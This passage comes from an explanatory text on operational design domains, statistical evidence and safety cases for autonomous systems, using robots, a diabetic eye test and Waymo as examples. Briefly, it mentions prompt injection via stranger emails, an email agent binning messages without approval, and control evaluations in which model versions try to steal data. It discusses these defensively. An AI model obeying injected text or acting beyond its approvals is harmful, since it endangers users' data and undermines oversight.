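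They could add a limit on wheel slip. The robot might then drive under police tape across the pavement, because police tape is not on the list. Since the ODD is restrictive, an investigator could say afterwards that the robot was outside it. This helps settle who was responsible, but the robot could not have stopped unless it had some way to recognise a situation missing from its list. For this reason ISO, which accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet, also calls for a fallback when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

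### A diabetic eye test

Medical regulators usually state the permitted conditions in a few sentences that name the patients, the equipment and the task. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. IDx-DR is a clear case of autonomous use because it was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

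The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It names one camera, the Topcon NW400. The software is authorised to detect retinopathy that is more than mild, and its output is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months. The FDA also warned against using the software on some groups, including pregnant patients and people who have had eye surgery or laser treatment on the retina.

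These limits closely follow the evidence. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 US primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a short training course. The researchers compared the software's results with those of expert graders, who had more detailed images.

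Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. This gives a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%, the figures the FDA announced. The published paper reports 87.2% and 90.7%. The targets set in advance were 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, but the experts who graded the images worked at an independent centre.

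The trial used the camera, task and kind of clinic that the authorisation specifies, so the permitted conditions nearly match the tested ones. But the authorisation sets no limit on how common the disease is. In the trial, where 24% of the analysed patients had the disease, 73% of positive results were correct. At the same error rates, this would fall to about 42% in a clinic where 8% of patients have it. Most false positives would lead to an unnecessary specialist appointment, which is less serious than a missed case.

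The medical limits also depend more on people than the robot's limits do. The software can reject a blurred photograph, but it cannot detect from one whether the patient is pregnant or has had an earlier diagnosis, so a member of staff has to know the limits and ask.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a system's **intended purpose** as the use its provider (roughly, the developer who puts it on the market) intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use". This is determined by what the provider says in its instructions and technical documentation, and also in its advertising and sales statements. If a provider promises on its website that its agent clears inboxes, that use may be part of the intended purpose even if the manual is more cautious.

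People often use AI systems in ways the provider did not intend, so the Act also defines **reasonably foreseeable misuse**. This is use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition includes even uses that the provider expressly forbade, if the provider could reasonably have expected them.

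For example, a clinic whose approved camera breaks might connect another brand to its eye-test software. The manufacturer never permitted this, but it is an obvious thing for a busy clinic to try. Misuse does not require bad intentions. Once the survey about the name "Autopilot" came out, hands-off driving was foreseeable, whatever the manual told drivers. Surveys, complaints and incident reports can make it harder for a provider to call a misuse unexpected.

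People can still dispute which uses are "reasonably" foreseeable, and the definition does not make the provider liable for every such use. The Act attaches duties to both terms, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk.

EU vehicle rules apply the same idea more concretely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. If the ODD allows people to stay in the car, the manufacturer must guard against their foreseeable misuse of it. If it does not, the parking feature must work only when there is no person or animal inside. The car therefore has to check this written condition itself, so compliance no longer depends on whether the owner has read the manual.

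### Why the list is never complete

Engineers often use machine learning for tasks whose rules they cannot write down, such as recognising a pedestrian. The same difficulty makes it hard to list the conditions in which the system works. People describe conditions in terms such as rain, light and road type, but a neural network may depend on details that nobody has thought to name. The skin-cancer network, for example, relied on surgical ink. Doctors writing an ODD for it would probably have listed the camera, the lighting and the patient's age, but not whether a colleague had marked the skin.

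No vocabulary for describing operating conditions can be exhaustive, so ASAM's concept paper aims for relative completeness. An operational design domain (ODD) must classify every attribute in its chosen vocabulary as inside or outside the domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) adds that possible traffic situations are endless and that a vehicle's surroundings change over time, so even a good list becomes outdated.

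The problem is smaller where people can control the surroundings, as they can in a factory but not on city pavements. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) describe an ODD for software that inspects photographs of welds. It limits the brightness of the image and allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 mm. A factory can keep the camera and the part within these limits.

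Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, want the railway industry to use ODDs for all its AI systems. They write that railways so far use AI only where safety does not depend on it. A German specification from 2025, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, already defines the concept for rail and describes how to maintain an ODD over time. If the conditions drift and developers have to retrain the model, they may also have to revise the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

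Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) explain in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that, in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies the concept to any AI-based system. They distinguish the parameters and their ranges from the relations between parameters, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often state the ranges, but many of the relations are almost impossible to define in advance. Ship designers face similar difficulties. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes an "operational envelope" that Rødseth and colleagues proposed for autonomous ships.

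### Deriving the conditions from data

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, want to replace the experts' list with a calculation from recorded data. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. The method surrounds every point with a smooth hill, which has a height of 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. In one dimension, with a width s, the height at x of the hill around a recorded value xᵢ is:

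aᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² ÷ 2s²)

The method then combines the hills into a single score between 0 and 1, which they call affinity:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − aₙ(x))

A condition is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Suppose the delivery robot has records at 10 °C and 14 °C, each hill is 2 °C wide, and the threshold is 0.5. At 12 °C each hill is 0.61 high, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39 = 0.85 and the robot may operate. At 18 °C the heights are 0.14 and almost 0, so the affinity is about 0.14 and the robot may not operate.

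The developer first decides what share of acceptable conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, then sets the threshold using records held back from the calculation. If the data also include conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearest hills until all of those conditions score well below the threshold.

This method can describe relations between conditions that separate ranges miss. If the robot has worked in the cold and in the rain but never in both at once, a table of ranges permits cold rain unless somebody rules it out. The hills exclude cold rain if it is far enough from every record. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on an aviation problem.

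The approach assumes that somebody has chosen the right things to measure. If the robot's records include air temperature but not grip, the frozen pavement looks like an ordinary cold morning. The approach also assumes that the system will behave similarly in conditions close to recorded ones, although a neural network may react sharply to a small change.

The data also have to come from conditions that belong in the ODD. A record alone shows only that a condition occurred, not that the system handled it well. The method merges near-identical records and ignores their number when it draws the boundary, so one trip at 14 °C extends the ODD as far as a thousand would. Christensen and colleagues keep the counts as separate evidence of coverage. A developer who wants the boundary to mark the validated domain would have to use those counts and the results of each trip.

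### Giving each condition a probability

A system's average performance depends on how often each permitted condition occurs, which a list of those conditions does not show. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Both results are correct, and both testers stayed inside the permitted domain. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

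Wiesbrock therefore attaches a probability distribution to the ODD. For automatic trains, the developer would specify the overall frequency of each condition, such as rain, fog or a level crossing, and a formula for each dependency, such as how temperature depends on the season. An algorithm would then calculate the probability of each combination of conditions, since stating them all directly would be unmanageable. Testers can use the distribution to draw cases in realistic proportions or to reweight the results of tests they have already run.

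This approach assumes that the developer knows the frequencies and that those frequencies will stay roughly the same. A train line that opens in a snowier region needs a new distribution, even if snow was already on the list. The developer also has to think of a condition before giving it a probability, so police tape would be missing here too.

A realistic sample of journeys can also miss rare dangers. If a situation occurs once in 100,000 journeys, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. The average result could look excellent even if the system failed every time the situation occurred. A distribution also sets no point at which the train has to stop. It therefore works better alongside hard limits than in place of them. The limits can rule out conditions in which a failure would be disastrous, and the distribution can make the test results representative of the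 remaining conditions.

### Domains for general-purpose models

A robot or an eye test has one job, but people use the same language model to write code, summarise contracts and ask about symptoms. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a stated domain, the number of possible uses makes the risks of such a model impossible to evaluate. Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within an ODD that has five categories:

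- **Application or domain:** the field of use, such as health, law or finance.
- **Users and agents:** the people who use the system, supervise it, supply its data or are the subject of its decisions.
- **Vector:** the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface.
- **Protected characteristics:** traits such as age, race, disability and language.
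- **Assets:** what the organisation could lose or damage, including data, money and staff.

The assessors go through the categories and record the hazards that could arise from each combination. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not represent some groups properly. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The classifier could therefore miss cancers on darker skin. The assessors rate each hazard by its severity and probability, propose measures against it, and repeat the rating until no unacceptable risk remains.

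The probabilities are a weak point, because Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating how likely an AI system is to fail is an open problem and leaves it outside the proposal. The categories help assessors think of hazards, but unlike those in ISO 34503, they contain no measurable ranges, so a deployer could not use them alone to decide whether a particular case is inside the domain.

Khlaaf argues that assessors can evaluate a general AI model for one task without first evaluating it for all conceivable tasks, even if nobody can list all its uses. In aviation, for comparison, authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment of a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. In the language of ODDs, this is the restrictive mode, in which a use that nobody has assessed is outside the permitted domain.

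The reply works well when one organisation controls the use. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge letters can have that use assessed, and does not need an assessment of the model's legal advice. The reply works less well for a public chatbot, because a user can switch from a recipe to a question about drug doses more easily than an airline can change an aircraft's purpose. The chatbot's developer would have to block unassessed uses, which is difficult, or accept that people will use it for much more than was assessed.

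Some failures also affect many applications at once. If a model loses instructions in long sessions, a separate assessment for each use may find the same fault dozens of times or miss it every time. Khlaaf answers that even when applications share a risk, the source and consequences of the harm can differ. For example, a lost instruction may lead to a bad summary in one product and deleted mail in another. But this is only a reason to assess each use in addition to testing the model itself.

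Listing some uses is worthwhile even though no one can list them all. An organisation can refuse to rely on a model for a task until someone has assessed that task, even if the model's developer allows almost any use.

### A sample domain for an email agent

An assessed use still needs limits that software or staff can check. The table below sketches a restrictive domain for an agent that tidies one person's inbox, like the one Summer Yue used. The numbers are again invented, and a deployer would replace them with values that its own tests support.

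| Attribute | Permitted | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox size | Up to 2,000 messages | Count from the mail server |
| Session | No compaction since the user's last instruction | Log of the agent software |
| Actions without approval | Read, label, archive, write drafts | Permission gate between the agent and the mail server |
| Actions with approval | Send a message, move a message to the bin | Confirmation button outside the conversation |
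| Forbidden actions | Empty the bin, change forwarding rules | Permission gate |
| Reversibility | The owner can undo every unapproved action for 30 days | Record of changes, plus a trial run of the undo function |
| Pace | Up to 20 changes per minute | Counter in the permission gate |

The deployer should also forbid the agent from sending anything, even with approval, in a session in which it has read mail from an unknown sender. A stranger's message can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, such as a request to forward private documents, and a hurried owner might approve sending them.

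Several of these conditions would have applied in Yue's case. Her inbox was probably too large, the software had compacted the conversation, and the agent was trying to bin messages without approval. The limit on inbox size is the least reliable condition because it is a proxy, like the robot's air temperature. A small inbox full of long messages could also trigger compaction, so the deployer needs the condition on the session as well.

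Reversibility needs similar care. The table lets the agent archive messages without asking because they are easy to restore. But if the agent archives an unread invoice and the owner finds it a month later, restoring the message does not cancel the late fee. The deployer could add a rule that the agent must not move unread messages.

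## How much evidence autonomous use requires

A deployer that lets an email agent handle inboxes of up to 2,000 messages needs evidence that the agent works at that size. How much evidence it needs depends on how often the deployer can accept a failure. One failure in 100 sessions may be tolerable if the inbox's owner can undo every mistake, but one death in 100 robotaxi trips would not be. Rare failures are the hardest to rule out because a test can easily end before one occurs.

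### The 3/n bound

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without failing, so 100 successes are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. Its chance of getting through 300 is only 5%.

Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

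(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which is 1% after 300 trials and 0.1% after 3,000. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the same record. The probability that the system's rate is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the trials. The limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n with one failure and 6.3 ÷ n with two.

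In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the 100 clean sessions before compaction give an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. After compaction the rate was 30%, so a user who still relied on that limit would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, and a developer's system actually fails 0.5% of the time. It has only a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is fairer, and Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for its length:

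n ≥ [z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² ÷ (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the failure rate the developer expects. Both z values are 1.645 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 5% chance of passing one that fails 1% of the time. The test then needs about 3,130 trials, ten times as many.

### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

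Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their benchmark, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

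Showing that a car is somewhat *better* than people takes far longer, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock's estimates ranged from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has nearly driven that distance. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant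 difference from human drivers.

### Why the mix of conditions matters

A delivery company runs its robot 10,000 times without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. But only 50 of the runs took place in rain at night, and for those conditions the limit is about 3 ÷ 50, or 6%.

The company then opens a second site, where 40% of runs will be in rain at night. It could truthfully advertise its record of 10,000 runs without a failure at both sites. In the worst case that fits this record, the robot fails 6% of the time in rain at night and never fails in other conditions. Its failure rate at the new site would then be 0.4 × 6%, or 2.4%, which is 80 times the limit for the old site.

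The company would need about 4,000 clean runs in rain at night to bring the limit for the new site down to 0.03%, and more daytime runs would not help. It could collect these runs faster by deliberately sending robots out on rainy nights, and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs at the site.

The same problem arises with groups of people. Wiesbrock describes a train that must miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the train roughly meets the requirement on average, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. The requirement and the evidence for meeting it therefore have to cover each group separately. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 million cases without a miss for each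 group, which is possible only in simulation, if at all.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. Repeating a test case therefore adds no evidence. The model's failure rate depends on which inputs it receives and how often, so Pai defines the rate as the total probability, in the stated domain, of the inputs the model gets wrong.

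Pai's example is a system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs on the ground at an airport. It examines 12 camera images as the aircraft approaches. If the network missed the sign in 10% of images and the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in all 12 would be one in a trillion. If fog or glare hid the sign in every image at once, the chance could be close to 10%. A developer who counted the images as independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

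The bound also assumes that the system stays the same. If a developer finds a fault after 2,000 runs and fixes it, the count should in principle start again, because the fix may have introduced another fault. Developers of driving software release new versions often, so a strict count might never grow large. Waymo combines miles from different versions and notes that separating them by version would weaken the statistics. This is reasonable if the newer versions are at least as good, but the total mileage does not prove that they are.

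Finally, somebody has to notice every failure. An agent that silently archives an important message may appear to have had a successful session.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no evidence about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes this as unrealistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Suppose earlier evidence makes engineers 90% confident that a car would cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 10% chance that it would cause 2. After 100 million miles without a death, their confidence in the lower rate should rise to about 98%. If they had started at 50%, it would rise to only 82%. Including earlier evidence reduces the miles needed, but the result depends on how reliable that evidence is.

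### Waymo's crash record

Researchers can draw serious conclusions about Waymo's safety without waiting for deaths, because injury crashes are much more common. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that US regulators require, and calculated human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same places and types of road and vehicle. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). It did not have a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types. Waymo conducted the study, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

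For the 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human benchmark to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For the any-injury comparison only, it also corrects the benchmark for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

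Three of the five cities had no serious crashes at all, so the 3/n rule applies directly.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's results show a 100% reduction in serious crashes in all three cities. In Los Angeles, this is strong evidence that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers do. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so Waymo could have had none by luck. Austin's result is borderline. It narrowly meets a threshold of 3 expected human crashes, but not the threshold of about 3.7 that applies with the two-sided confidence intervals Waymo uses.

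An independent study for IIHS, the insurers' research organisation, supports the overall finding. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

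The absence of fatal crashes in the study is weak evidence that the fleet was safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none over 50 million miles.

Results for individual cities varied much more. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Waymo itself reports a 90% lower rate of injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different crashes over different periods, and IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the wider urban area, while Waymo adjusted for the busier streets its cars use.

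Empty cars also make driverless cars look safer in the comparison, because fewer people can be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies with those of human drivers. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction.

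These results apply only to the places and conditions where the cars drove. The comparisons exclude freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened. None of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to Waymo's reliance on roads it has mapped in advance. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without staff in Denver, where winters are snowy. Its record in Phoenix is evidence of how well its cars handle traffic, but not of how well their sensors and brakes work in a snowstorm. This is one reason companies enter new cities in stages. A low average crash rate can also hide a specific defect, and Waymo had to issue recalls in 2026.

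### Evidence from simulation, trials and samples

Cars accumulate miles slowly, and most of those miles are ordinary driving, so developers also run deliberate tests, such as simulations that can repeat a rare danger thousands of times. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence about those crashes, but it cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only an automated car would cause, and the result depends on how accurately the simulator models sensors, roads and other people.

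In a scenario test of a self-driving car, engineers stage a situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, on a closed track or in a simulator. A pass shows that the car can handle that situation under the test conditions, but not how often it will meet the situation or what it will do in one that nobody thought to stage.

Developers can also count minor events in place of rare serious ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained staff on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions. Using minor collisions to predict deaths assumes that the same changes reduce both. But a car that brakes early may avoid serious crashes and be hit from behind more often at low speed.

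In a **silent trial**, the system runs on live cases and records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Hospitals use silent trials for diagnostic models, and carmakers record what their software would have done while a person drives, often calling this shadow mode. The system gets the same incomplete or late data as it would in real use, and its outputs cannot influence the outcomes it predicts. A children's hospital in Toronto ran a silent trial of a model that predicts blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance. Kwong and colleagues, who described the trial in 2022, traced the problem partly to changes in patients' ages and image format. After corrections, the model did well in further silent trials.

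A silent trial records what a system would do without letting it act, so it cannot show what would happen afterward. If a self-driving system would have braked, the trial does not reveal whether the car behind could have stopped. An email agent that only lists proposed deletions never has to work with the inbox those deletions would leave. The trial also misses errors that would build up from one step to the next.

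When live testing is too slow, a deployer can sample its own past cases, have experts determine the right answers and compare them with the system's. The sample has to be random within each group of interest, include cases the system did not flag and contain enough cases from small groups. A hospital whose system catches all 50 sampled cases of a disease in children still cannot rule out that the system misses up to 6% of such cases.

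### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence covers a whole domain, so someone has to explain how the different kinds combine. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Some regulators now require one. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists many hazards and topics the case must cover, but sets no required mileage or acceptable crash rate.

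The table below gives a much shortened safety case for the delivery robot from the previous section. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot hits a person in at most one of 10,000 close encounters |
| Context | The written operational design domain, one robot model and one software version |
| Argument | The robot detects people at least 1.5 m ahead and can brake to a stop within 1 m |
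| Evidence | Detection tests on local footage, braking tests on wet slopes, and 30,000 close encounters without a collision |
| Doubts | Ice may lengthen the braking distance, and the robot may not recognise someone lying down |

The company starts with a claim precise enough that evidence could disprove it. It then states the conditions in which the claim applies and breaks the claim into smaller ones that it can test. Here, the robot must see a person in time and be able to stop. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and the 30,000 encounters test them together, since 3 ÷ 30,000 is one in 10,000. Finally, the company or an independent reviewer looks for reasons the argument could be wrong. The company must answer each doubt with more evidence, a tighter limit or an admission that some risk remains.

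For the part of the robot that recognises people, the company could use AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. AMLAS has six stages. The developer:

1. defines the component's role and the conditions in which it will work;
2. turns the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as how far away it must detect a person;
3. shows that the data cover those conditions;
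4. justifies how it trained the model;
5. tests the model on data that the training team has not used;
6. checks that it still meets the requirements once installed in the robot.

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If the developer finds in the third stage that the data contain few people in wheelchairs, it has to collect more data or change the conditions set in the first stage.

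The second stage is often difficult because a safety target for a whole machine does not specify how accurate a neural network must be. For the airport warning system, Pai starts with a limit of one loss of the warning per 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how the parts can fail then allows the sign detector 2 failures in 10,000 flights. By the 3/n rule, proving this directly would take 15,000 flights without a missed sign.

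Suppose the grocery company starts delivering crates of drinks. The robot weighs 30 kg, and its load rises from 10 kg to 30 kg. With the same braking force, its braking distance rises in proportion to the total weight, from 0.7 m to 1.05 m. The argument depended on the robot stopping within 1 m, so it no longer holds. Yet the company has changed neither the robot nor its software, and every condition in the written domain is still met. The test results are still correct, but they come from robots carrying lighter loads.

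The mistake was leaving the load out of the safety case's context section. The safety case could then become invalid without anyone lying or ignoring a rule, and nothing in it would prompt a manager to reopen it. A useful context section therefore includes facts that seem too obvious to write down, along with the part of the argument that depends on each.

Waymo uses a safety case, meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", to decide whether a new version is ready. It keeps this decision separate from its published crash comparison, which it uses later to check whether the process worked.

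### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed four main kinds of argument. A developer could argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first kind has the simplest evidence, because tests can show that a model fails at dangerous tasks, but this argument stops working as models improve.

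In 2025 Korbak and colleagues sketched a case of the second kind for the claim that an AI agent working inside the company that built it will not leak sensitive data. Testers create versions of the model that try to steal data in a copy of the working environment, and the company measures how often its controls catch them. The argument holds only if the testers have drawn out the model's full ability to steal data, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the copy, and the company extrapolates cautiously from the test results.

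The claim that the controls work equally well in real use could fail because of distribution shift. If the company gives the agent a new tool or access to another database after the test, the copy no longer matches the real environment, much as with the robot's heavier load. But the sketch names a specific agent, workplace and harm, which makes such a change easier to spot. A claim that a general-purpose model is "safe" for hundreds of millions of users lacks that context. In its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, published in 2025, Anthropic focused on one kind of harm, as the sketch does, and judged the risk to be very low but not negligible.

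### When waiting for certainty costs lives

Requiring strong evidence before allowing a system's use also harms people if the system is already safer than what it would replace. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, modelled the effects of allowing automated cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

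Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year on trips that automated cars could take over. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 100 of those deaths each year. Waiting five years for cars that are 90% safer would therefore lead to 500 more deaths, provided that using the first cars early did not delay the better ones. Early use could speed up progress by exposing the software to more situations.

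Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state highway safety offices, made a similar argument after the IIHS study. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, he contrasts expecting automated cars to be flawless with "quietly accepting a human driving record" in which many people die each year.

One argument against allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers is that regulators cannot know when a car has met that standard. At the US death rate, showing an improvement that small with 95% confidence, and with an 80% chance of detecting it, would take about 55 billion miles of driving, roughly 200 times Waymo's total. In practice, the rule would admit cars that developers believe are 10% safer, and some of them would be more dangerous than human drivers. Requiring a larger improvement would make that mistake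 less likely, and regulators could verify it with far fewer miles.

An early start may also delay the better cars. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. In the example above, if a scandal kept the 90% safer cars off the road for one extra year, 900 more people would die, which is more than the early start had saved.

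Extra travel can cancel a small safety advantage. If autonomous cars are 10% safer per mile but cheap rides lead people to travel 12% further, total deaths rise slightly. With crash rates 80% lower, as Waymo reports for injuries, robotaxis would have to drive five times the miles they replaced to cancel the benefit. The average human driver is also a low standard for some purposes, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a service "safe".

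These replies are strongest against deploying cars that are barely safer than human drivers, and much weaker against deploying Waymo's in Phoenix or Los Angeles, where the measured reductions are large. Keeping Waymo's cars off those streets until they were nearly perfect would probably lead to more injuries. The case for deploying quickly is much weaker in a snowy city, because it depends on the car already being safer than the drivers it would replace, and nobody has measured that there yet.

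## How use is extended to new conditions, rechecked and withdrawn

A company that wants to run robotaxis in a snowy city can learn a lot from simulators and staffed test drives, but eventually it has to let the cars drive there alone. It can limit the harm from a mistake by extending their use in stages. It starts with a few trips and has people review each one. Once the system meets a threshold set in advance, the company changes one condition, such as the weather or the number of users, and measures performance again. If results fall below a second threshold, the company returns to the previous stage or stops.

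The first threshold has to count every case, including those in earlier failed batches. Suppose a company will extend its delivery robot's use after a batch of 50 trips without a failure. A robot that fails on 2% of trips has a 36% chance of passing on any one batch. If the company keeps running new batches until the robot passes, it has a 90% chance of passing within five.

Changing one condition at a time makes failures easier to explain. If a robot starts working in a new district and carrying heavier loads in the same week, and collisions rise, it is unclear which change to reverse. Risky combinations, such as rain at night, still need their own stage.

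Withdrawing a system also takes preparation, because someone needs the authority to order it and people have to be able to take over the work. A clinic that has reassigned the nurses who handled prescription renewals may keep a failing system running because it has no alternative. The deployer should also decide what evidence would justify resuming use, as Waymo did when it returned to freeways after a recall.

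### Using past safe operation to justify the next stage

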